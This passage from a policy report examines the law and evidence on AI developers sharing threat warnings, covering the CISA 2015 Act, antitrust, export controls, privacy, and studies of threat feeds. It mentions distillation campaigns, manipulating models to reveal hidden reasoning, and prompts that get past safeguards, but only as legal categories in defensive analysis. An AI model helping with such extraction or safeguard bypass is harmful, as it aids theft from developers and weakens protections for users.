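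A company that knowingly leaves irrelevant personal details in a warning loses the Act's protections for that warning. DHS and DOJ advise particular care with user-written text, which would include prompts. If a distiller's prompts all contain the same odd instruction, a developer could share that instruction without the rest of the conversation.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, privacy was a main concern when Congress debated the Act, but recent reviews by inspectors general have not found that anyone violated it by sharing personal information.

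### Lawsuits, public records and regulators

A court must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a company for sharing an indicator in line with the Act. This protection covers warnings between companies, including those sent through an ISAC. The company that supplied the information stays protected even if the ISAC later mishandles it.

A developer that warns the government about an attacker gets immunity from lawsuits over the warning if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's system, which CISA runs and which accepts emails, web forms and automated reports. It can then discuss the same indicator with the FBI and remain immune. If it goes to the FBI first, it doesn't get this immunity, even if the FBI forwards the report to CISA at once. Even without immunity, though, reporting a suspected crime to the police rarely leads to liability.

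No agency that receives an indicator can release it under freedom of information laws, and the company that shared it keeps any trade secret protection it had. These rules cover only indicators and defensive measures, not everything an executive might say at a private ANCHOR-CI meeting.

Governments also may not use the indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, although they may use them to help write cybersecurity rules. This limit may not relieve the fear created by the June 2026 order against Anthropic, because Amazon's chief executive raised the flaw in conversations with officials rather than by submitting an indicator under the Act. It is also uncertain whether a court would treat an emergency export order as the kind of regulation the Act forbids.

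The Act doesn't require anyone to share a warning or to act on one. It covers sharing with foreign companies but not with foreign governments. A US developer could warn Mistral under the Act, but would have to rely on other law to warn Britain's AI Security Institute.

### An address, a group of accounts and an employee

| What the developer wants to share | Does the Act protect it? | On whose reading |
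|---|---|---|
| A network address used in a break-in | Yes | DHS and DOJ give almost the same example |
| Accounts used for adversarial distillation | Doubtful | The head of an industry sharing group thinks the definitions could cover much of what AI needs, while sponsors of a new bill see no equivalent protection |
| A suspicion about a named employee | Usually not | DHS and DOJ consider personnel records unlikely to relate directly to a threat |

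The guidance clearly allows a company to share log entries showing that a network address gained unauthorised access to its network. The company may also describe the types of files the intruder took, so a developer could warn others that someone was looking for model weights.

Distillation is a harder case because of how Congress defined a cybersecurity threat. The definition covers an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information on it. It excludes an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service".

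A distiller who uses stolen credentials does more than break the terms of service, and a business contract for API access may not be a consumer agreement. Manipulating a model into revealing its hidden reasoning also arguably harms the confidentiality of information. These cases probably fit the definition.

But a company that pays for its accounts and collects millions of ordinary answers may not have harmed the system or exposed anything secret. DHS and DOJ note that the definition excludes authorised activities, such as heavy use of bandwidth, even if they incidentally cause problems. A distiller's lawyer could argue that sending many requests is similar.

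Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that there is "a good argument" that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but that he would "absolutely" like Congress to add distillation. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from the office of Sen. Adam Schiff, takes the stricter view that current law has no equivalent protection for sharing AI threats. Schiff is sponsoring a bill to provide one, so his office has a reason to emphasise the gap.

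AFCEA reports that the September advisory on distillation recommends sharing between model providers, and that it describes the use of several cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection as a breach of the US companies' terms of service. That description is accurate, but Congress excluded conduct that is wrong only because it breaches such terms, so the advisory doesn't settle whether the law protects the sharing.

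The Act usually doesn't cover suspicions about an employee. A manager's impression that an engineer is disloyal doesn't describe an attack on an information system, and the guidance lists disciplinary records and performance reviews among the things a company should normally leave out. If an employee's account copied model weights, the developer could share the method and the server that received the files, but could share the employee's name only if others needed it to detect or prevent the attack.

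The developer can still report the employee to the police, because the Act doesn't restrict lawful reports of suspected crimes. Telling a rival is much riskier, because the employee could sue for defamation if the accusation is false, and the developer couldn't rely on the Act to have the case dismissed.

### A law that keeps expiring

The Act first expired on 30 September 2025, just as the government shut down. Two weeks later, Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) reported that companies were consulting their lawyers more often and sharing more slowly with the government. Such delays are a serious problem because lists of network addresses go stale quickly. Sharing was still legal, but Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* warned that it had become riskier, particularly between private companies.

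Congress has since revived the Act through several temporary funding bills. In September 2026 it moved the expiry date from the end of that month to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The Act has lapsed twice according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), but "a handful" of times according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

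Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, for instance by sending the FBI to their headquarters. Paul is angry that the agency CISA tried to influence how companies moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul is confusing the agency with the law.

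Peters has the better argument about the Act, which covers technical traces of attacks and gives the government no power to remove posts. But Paul's concern about government pressure doesn't depend on the Act. Many people want the Act renewed, and he is using that to get a separate rule he hasn't been able to pass.

Peters has proposed two bills that would extend the Act until September 2035. One of them would also protect companies retroactively for what they shared during the 2025 lapse. A House committee unanimously approved another extension to 2035, but by October the full House hadn't voted on it.

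In November about three dozen business groups urged Congress to renew the cybersecurity information-sharing law for ten years (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026). The groups included banks and utilities (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law*, 2026). They wanted the renewal included in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

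They argue partly that short-term renewals make it hard for companies to plan. A company may spend months writing contracts and building software to exchange warnings automatically, and it has less reason to do so if the legal protection could disappear within weeks. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State called short-term renewals "counterproductive" (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026).

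The damage so far seems modest. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing among companies, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He would prefer a medium-term renewal that gives Congress time to add AI threats. Such a renewal seems better for AI developers than ten more years of the same definitions, unless Congress agrees to update them separately. CISA's 2025 playbook for AI companies refers to the Act's protections, so a lapse also weakens what the agency can offer them.

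Matishak reported that the Act would expire on 11 December unless Congress acted. On 8 December the House introduced a funding bill that would extend it to 19 March 2027. Democrats will take control of the Senate in January, and Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor of one of Peters's ten-year bills, is expected to replace Paul as chair. A renewal to March would therefore leave the next decision to a committee that is more likely to approve a long extension.

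### What antitrust law lets competitors tell each other

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal without examining their benefits. They usually judge information exchanges by weighing any harm to competition against the benefits. A private plaintiff who wins can recover three times the damage, which encourages company lawyers to be cautious.

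In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint policy statement that they didn't believe antitrust should be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", according to Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014).

The DOJ and FTC reasoned that threat information is highly technical and very different from information about prices or output. Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* adds that sharing it can lower costs, which benefits customers. If Anthropic tells Google which address an intruder used, Google can block that address but can't use it to work out what Anthropic will charge.

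Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014) explains that companies still need safeguards to keep commercial secrets out of their warnings. The table applies the agencies' reasoning to five things a developer might discuss with a competitor.

| Subject of the discussion | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| The network address of an intruder | Low |
| The wording of prompts that a distiller uses | Probably low, if it reveals nothing about prices or plans |
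| How much a suspicious reseller spends with each developer | High, because it reveals prices and customers |
| An agreement that both will refuse to serve the reseller | High, because it could be a boycott |
| An agreement to delay new models so that nobody can distil them | High, because it restricts what the companies sell |

The 2015 Act later exempted the exchange of indicators from antitrust law, but it doesn't authorise boycotts, price-fixing or exchanges of customer lists. The limit on customer lists makes it harder to share information about distillation, because a list of 300 suspicious accounts is also, in a sense, a list of 300 customers. A developer can reduce the antitrust risk by sharing the accounts' network addresses and common prompts without saying who the customers are or what they buy.

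Each developer should also decide for itself how to respond. If OpenAI warns Anthropic about a reseller, and Anthropic checks its own records and closes the reseller's account, Anthropic can show that it had its own reasons. But if the two companies agree beforehand to close the reseller's accounts, the reseller can argue that its main suppliers conspired against it.

### What AI companies are afraid of

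AI companies have complained about antitrust uncertainty for years. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that staff at leading developers often blame their company's lawyers for the lack of cooperation. Antitrust law depends so much on the facts of each case that a lawyer can't tell researchers to call their counterparts at a rival whenever they find a problem, and start-ups have fewer lawyers to ask.

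Meserole testified that the Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", he said, because of antitrust concerns. So the exchange on distillation that Bloomberg reported in April 2026 may have helped companies recognise campaigns but not plan a common response.

The fear of antitrust liability seems exaggerated for simple warnings. Just Security cites no case in which anyone sued a company for telling a competitor about an attack, and the agencies' 2014 reasoning applies to AI developers as well as to banks. The fear is more reasonable when companies act jointly. If several developers agreed to release a new model only to trusted customers at first, they might slow down distillers, but everyone else would have fewer products to choose from.

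The agencies have made the position less clear since 2014. In late 2024 they withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They later asked for comments on a replacement, and RAND and others urged them to address AI security. They had issued no guidance on the subject when Just Security published its article, some time after late July 2026. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

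New guidance would help but couldn't fully protect companies. The 2014 statement provided no safe harbour from lawsuits, and private plaintiffs and state authorities can bring their own cases. That is one reason Congress put an antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act.

### A bill for threats specific to AI

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. It would give AI developers a defence against antitrust claims when they work together in good faith and solely to address certain security risks. These include theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that significantly threatens national security, and AI that helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

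Developers could also agree to delay a model because of such a risk, if they told the Justice Department first. They would have to limit how their staff used a competitor's information. The department could still ask a court to stop them if their conduct broke antitrust law. The Just Security article was written by people who helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, and Google supports the bill.

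An earlier amendment by Latta, which the House Rules Committee published in June, would have let the attorney general or the FTC deny an exemption to companies they found were not acting in good faith. The July bill instead makes companies prove their good faith in court.

This protection would be weaker than the 2015 Act's. The Act requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit over an indicator that a company shared properly, but under the new bill, the company might have to go through much of a trial to prove its defence.

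The bill's list of countries could also be a problem. The distillation provision wouldn't cover a network of false accounts that turned out to belong to an American company, and a developer often can't tell at first who runs such a network. Congress could fix this by protecting companies that reasonably suspect a listed country is responsible, even if they are wrong.

### Export controls on technical detail

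US export controls apply to some technical information as well as to goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if it happens inside an office in San Francisco. This matters to AI developers because many of their employees are foreign citizens.

Sharing a file fingerprint or network address is unlikely to cause trouble under export control law, but sharing a detailed account of how an unreleased model helps someone make a weapon might. Meserole asked Congress for guidance on what companies may share under that law. Companies have another reason to want this guidance since the June order against Anthropic, which barred even the company's own foreign employees from using two models.

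The 2015 Act may help here too. In their guidance, DHS and DOJ interpret its phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" as overriding any conflicting federal law, which would seem to include export controls. But the override would cover only the indicator itself. If a prompt that gets past a safeguard counts as a way to defeat a security control, a developer could share it, but might need a licence to send a foreign company the weapon instructions the model wrote in response.

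### Privacy and employment law

The 2014 statement dealt only with antitrust and didn't reduce companies' liability under privacy laws, as Braverman pointed out in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014). One such law, the Stored Communications Act, limits when some online services may disclose what their customers write. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but a developer that shares prompts mainly to protect a competitor may find that exception hard to use.

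If the prompts count as indicators, the 2015 Act overrides that limit. Otherwise, the developer loses both its antitrust exemption and its main defense against a privacy claim. The doubt about how to classify distillation therefore affects the developer's position under both antitrust and privacy law.

Employment law makes shared lists of suspicious workers especially risky. An organisation that collected reports on individuals and gave them to employers could fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people the right to see and dispute some reports used in hiring. If developers then agreed not to hire anyone on the list, they could also face an antitrust case. In 2010 the Justice Department settled with Google, Apple and four other companies over agreements not to recruit each other's staff.

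### European data protection and competition law

The 2015 Act can't override European law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a network address can be personal data if the company holding it has a realistic legal way to find out who used it. A developer that shares such addresses needs a legal basis and may share only what it needs to.

The GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest, so it doesn't prevent ordinary warnings. It has stricter rules for personal data about suspected crimes, and a company that sends personal data from Europe to the United States also needs a lawful way to transfer it. A European office could often avoid these restrictions by sending a file fingerprint or a description of the attacker's method, neither of which identifies anyone.

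EU competition law also restricts agreements and exchanges of sensitive information between competitors, with fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. As under US law, companies face little risk when they share technical warnings, and much more if they discuss prices. The NIS2 directive encourages companies to exchange information about cyber threats, but doesn't exempt them from competition law. A US developer with European customers therefore can't assume that a joint plan approved by Congress is also legal in the EU.

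### When a warning singles out a nationality

An agency that learns of a Chinese plan to recruit AI engineers may want to tell developers which employees are at risk. If it tells developers to watch their Chinese staff, those that comply could break the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat workers worse because of their national origin, with a narrow exception for some jobs with national security requirements.

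Such a warning is also a poor way to find spies. Suppose a developer has 1,000 Chinese employees and two of them are passing secrets to a foreign government. A warning about the whole group would cast suspicion on 998 innocent people and draw attention away from employees outside the group. It would also miss a North Korean operative who applied for a job under a stolen American identity.

The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, which included prosecutions for economic espionage, in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he hadn't found that bias had driven the cases, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of unequal treatment. Employees who expect such treatment may be less willing to report approaches by foreign officials, and their company's security team needs those reports.

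Developers can usually share a description of suspicious behaviour instead of a suspect's nationality. A warning to look for employees who upload chip designs to personal cloud accounts would have described what Linwei Ding did at Google and applied equally to employees of any nationality.

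## Does sharing threat information reduce attacks?

Sharing threat information almost certainly stops some attacks, because a company can block a malicious file once it knows the file's fingerprint. The case for protecting sharing in law depends on this effect, but it is hard to say how many attacks sharing stops. The main studies measure the warnings, not what happened to the attackers, and they find that shared lists miss many threats and often arrive late. For AI developers, it is unclear from the published disclosures whether distillation fell after rivals began warning each other.

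### What would count as evidence

Sharing threat information works if companies discover attacks sooner, if an attacker who got into one company fails more often at the next, or if attackers have to spend more to get the same result. The number of indicators exchanged, such as addresses and file fingerprints, doesn't measure any of these. Companies could exchange a million addresses that nobody searches for, or a single file fingerprint that protects a hundred companies.

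Counting reported attacks can mislead too, because sharing helps developers notice attacks they would have missed. Suppose distillers run 100 campaigns a year and developers detect 30. After the developers start sharing, the distillers run only 80, but the developers detect 48. Reported campaigns have risen by 60 percent even though the actual number has fallen by a fifth.

Companies that join a sharing group may already have better security teams, so comparing them with other companies doesn't show whether sharing reduces attacks. A fairer test would send each warning to a randomly chosen half of the members a day before the rest, then compare how many companies in each half the attacker breached. Such a test would be hard to arrange because few security chiefs would agree to receive warnings late.

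### The US government's automated service

Since 2016, CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes threat indicators between agencies and companies in a format their software can read. In 2024 the Homeland Security inspector general criticised CISA for a steep decline in the service's use, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The inspector general's follow-up review, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), has figures up to 2024.

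| Year | Participating organisations | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Two organisations account for most of the swings in the number of indicators shared since 2021. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing them in 2022, citing unspecified security concerns about moving information out of its own system. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and supplied 89 percent of that year's indicators in the collection open to all participants. Neither change is evidence of how many attacks the service prevented.

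The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $1.20 per indicator in 2024. If it cost the same to run in 2023, the figure that year was about $11. By this measure, the service became nearly ten times more efficient because one company signed up.

CISA had done little to attract others. The Record reported that the agency paused promotion of the service in May 2022 without explanation, and that at least one major organisation found the service only through its own research. Participants in a separate CISA partnership complained that it was slow to act on tips.

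Sharing more indicators didn't necessarily improve their quality. A review by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress in improving the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, although 2020 was the service's busiest year. Private participants did tell the inspector general's staff in the latest review that the service was useful and helped protect their systems. But only ten of the 135 participants the staff asked replied, none of them federal agencies, and organisations that had stopped paying attention to the service were probably less likely to answer.

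### How much do the lists cover?

Companies buy, download or exchange lists of indicators, called "feeds". In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of suspicious network addresses and eight of malware fingerprints for nearly eight months. Their sources included public blocklists, a paid service that combines other feeds, and Facebook's ThreatExchange, where hundreds of companies share data.

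The feeds had little in common. Of the addresses listed for scanning the internet for weaknesses, 73 percent appeared in only one feed, as did over 97 percent of addresses linked to malware, spam, software exploits or networks of hijacked computers. The researchers found a similar pattern in data from 2016.

Even expensive threat feeds overlap little. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared reports and indicators from two leading vendors, which they accessed through an internship at one of the vendors' customers. Such vendors charge around $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both claimed to track the same 22 threat actors, but on average only 2.5 to 4 percent of the indicators for those actors appeared in both feeds. When both listed an indicator, the slower vendor did so about a month after the other. The researchers counted an indicator as valid for 360 days,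 so their method was more likely to overstate the overlap than to understate it.

These results suggest that an attacker detected by one vendor can often keep using the same address against the other vendor's customers, because the other vendor usually never lists it. This casts doubt on a common claim about raising attackers' costs. Bouwman and colleagues quote an executive at the security company CrowdStrike as saying that an attacker detected on one machine has to scrap all its infrastructure. That may be true if the attacker targets only customers of the company that detected it.

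### Two readings of low overlap

Low overlap between sources could mean that each adds something the others lack, or that each covers too little to rely on.

Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 addresses that belong to one hacking group, and 30 addresses are on both lists. If each vendor found its addresses at random, the second list includes 3 percent of the addresses on the first, so it probably includes about 3 percent of all the group's addresses. The group would then have about 33,000 addresses, and the two lists together would cover about 6 percent of them.

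Suppose one vendor protects banks, the other protects government ministries, and the group mostly uses separate addresses for each. The overlap could then be the same even if the group had only 1,970 addresses in total and the two vendors had together found all of them.

Researchers need an independent count of the attackers to tell these cases apart. Li and colleagues got one for scanning from a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses that receives traffic from people who scan the whole internet. In three months it recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the scanning feeds combined contained 1.7 percent of them, and only around 10 percent of the scanning addresses that had contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

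The feeds therefore cover very little scanning. The same may not be true of the attacks AI developers worry about most, because a network telescope can't detect an intruder who goes straight to one company's server. Missing a crude scanner also matters less than missing the server that is about to receive stolen weights.

Because lists of threat indicators overlap little, finding no match on one list doesn't show that a company is safe. The low overlap also makes a suspicion harder to confirm, because a second source will seldom have the same indicator.

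In interviews with 14 security professionals who use paid threat intelligence feeds, Bouwman and colleagues found that customers cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time. They also used the reports to understand threats and inform business decisions. A feed can satisfy customers in these ways without preventing many attacks.

### Bigger groups and richer warnings

If each source sees only a few threats, a much larger group might see more. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with over 4,000 members that published a free blocklist of malicious websites. The group mostly collected what industry sources already had. Existing detection systems had already identified 58.4 percent of the website domains when the group listed them.

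The volunteers did better on COVID-19, their original subject. Existing systems already included only 25.1 percent of the domains related to COVID-19 when the group listed them, according to *Helping hands*. But these domains made up 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the blocklist, because the group had shifted its focus to ordinary abuse such as phishing. This is mildly encouraging for the Frontier Model Forum, which is tiny but restricts itself to threats specific to frontier AI. It also suggests that an AI-ISAC would add little if it mainly forwarded general warnings.

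*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined the contents of about 6 million threat records in the STIX format, drawn from ten public sources and covering 2014 to 2023. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90 percent of the records. Only 0.09 percent of the indicators came with a rule that security software could use to detect the attack automatically.

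The speed of sharing varied a lot by type of information. About 72 percent of the malicious web addresses appeared no later than they did on VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files and links for checking. Malware signatures appeared significantly later, which is a problem because more than half of malware samples are active for only 24 hours, according to research that Jin and colleagues cite. The sources also shared only about 2,063 unique records a day, while one testing institute registers over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily.

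These sources were public, so they may reflect little of what security staff tell each other privately. A trusted colleague at another company might explain an attacker's whole method over the phone, and a study of public records would miss that.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* on 20 November 2026, drawing partly on a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities. Several of the experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. Better threat sharing is one of the report's 16 policy options, which GAO doesn't rank. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* also recommends more effective sharing, alongside stronger security practices, better software and faster responses. Expert support is a good reason to try sharing, but it doesn't show how much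 sharing reduces attacks.

### Did distillers change their behaviour?

Researchers could compare distillation before and after several events. Anthropic named three Chinese companies in February 2026, three developers were reportedly sharing information about distillation by April, and US agencies named six companies in September.

Distillation didn't stop after the first two. OpenAI linked part of the campaign it detected in early July to people associated with Moonshot, which Anthropic had already named. If OpenAI was right, public exposure five months earlier hadn't deterred them. The campaign may have focused on hidden reasoning because account controls had tightened, but the operators might have wanted the reasoning anyway.

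Anthropic's February report and the agencies' September advisory give totals for the campaigns. Without monthly counts made the same way before and after information sharing began, readers can't tell whether distillation shrank, moved to developers outside the Forum such as xAI, or became harder to detect. Distillers could also have switched to buying other people's conversations, in which case the developers' account records would show less distillation even though it continued.

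Developers could publish figures that help show whether sharing reduces attacks, without revealing their methods. The most useful would be the average number of exchanges a distiller's account completes before a developer closes it. If that number fell from about 670, as in Anthropic's February figures, to 300 after sharing began, distillers would need more than twice as many accounts to collect the same data. Unlike the number of reported campaigns, this average wouldn't rise just because developers got better at detection, though it would still leave out accounts they never found.

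### What carries over from malware and bank fraud

A malicious file can infect thousands of companies, so the first victim's warning can help all the others, while a warning within the Frontier Model Forum can help only five. But each of the five has a lot to lose, and distillers tend to target several developers at once.

AI developers also have an advantage over companies that fight malware. A distiller has to send requests to the model it wants to copy, so all the traffic passes through the developer or its resellers. Six developers and a few cloud providers could, in principle, see nearly all the requests to the members' models, while no group of that size could see most of the world's malware.

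Banks warn each other about accounts that receive stolen money. This works partly because a fraudster needs somewhere to put the money, and banks have to check the identity of anyone who opens an account. An account with an AI developer is usually much easier to open and to replace. Banks can also measure their success more easily, since customers notice when their money disappears, whereas a developer doesn't lose anything it can count when a rival trains on the answers its model gives.

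### Sharing, or something else?

How much sharing can achieve depends on how easily attackers can replace closed accounts. Anthropic's February report described about 24,000 accounts, whose answers would have cost up to about $6 million at list prices. If sharing let developers close each account after half as many exchanges, the distillers would need 48,000 accounts to collect as many answers. The table shows their total cost at two invented prices for a new account.

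| Price of a new account | Cost without sharing | Cost with sharing | Increase from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $6.12 million | $6.24 million | 2% |
| $100 | $8.4 million | $10.8 million | 29% |

If accounts cost $5, sharing hardly matters. Identity checks that raised the price to $100 would increase the distillers' costs by 37 percent without sharing and by 76 percent with it. So rivals' warnings would probably help a developer more if it also made accounts harder to open. But identity checks delay honest customers and require the developer to collect sensitive documents, and resellers can get around them by paying people with genuine documents to open accounts.

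Simple internal controls often work better than warnings against software attacks. In the LiteLLM attack, a warning could have prevented an infection only if someone had found the problem, told other companies and got them to act within about 40 minutes. Waiting a day before installing new packages would have prevented infection without any warning. Sharing information was more useful in the clean-up.

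GAO describes a similar case from February 2026, in which an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords. The attacker got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. Adding that step would have protected them better than a list of the attacker's addresses. A rival's warning would not have exposed Linwei Ding either, because he did his copying in Google's own systems, where Google needed to notice the uploads sooner.

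Sharing threat information helps more when a company can't detect the threat on its own, such as when a foreign agency is preparing an attack or when someone trying to copy models by training on their outputs spreads requests across several developers. A company that still lacks basic protections should spend money on those first. Once its defences are good, it will probably gain more from learning what others have seen.

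Prosecution can remove a thief for a while, but it is slow. Ding took files in 2022 and 2023, and a jury convicted him in 2026. Prosecution also does little against distillers whom US police can't reach. Sharing can help prosecutors, because logs from three developers make a stronger case than logs from one. But investigators may want a company to leave an intruder's account open while they collect evidence, and if several companies know about the intruder, one may block the intruder and reveal the investigation.

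### What can go wrong

Shared lists of supposedly malicious addresses contain mistakes that could hurt innocent people. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing on such lists. A company that automatically blocked every listed address would have cut its staff off from services they use for work.

Information about who is responsible can also be wrong. Jin and colleagues found incorrect information in 19 percent of the data on threat actors. They checked whether people had filled in the records as the format intends, so this isn't a rate of false accusations. But a security tool that reads a wrong value from one of these records may still show an analyst the wrong culprit.

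A false accusation could do more damage in AI than in most industries because there are few frontier developers. A business that one bank wrongly rejects can try hundreds of others. If the Forum's six members all acted on the same mistaken warning, a business could lose access to most of the leading American models at once. The sender should therefore pass on corrections to everyone who received the warning, and recipients should tell the customer enough to appeal.

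Warnings can also help attackers. According to GAO, investigators in June 2026 uncovered a laboratory where an attacker's AI agents searched security research for new techniques and tested malicious code against different security products. An attacker with such a system could read a published warning and find a way to evade detection within hours. Commercial vendors vet their customers partly to keep attackers from learning what the vendors have detected. Vetting six companies is easier than vetting 4,000 volunteers, but a smaller group also sees fewer attacks.

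A central store of warnings is worth stealing because a distiller could use it to learn which of its accounts the developers had recognised and, by elimination, which they hadn't. Security concerns can also shrink a programme: CISA's automated service lost most of its data after one federal agency left over such concerns. A sharing group can limit the damage from a theft by deleting addresses once they expire and leaving customers' prompts with the company that received them. It would still need to record how many matches each warning produced, so that people could later work out whether the warnings had helped.
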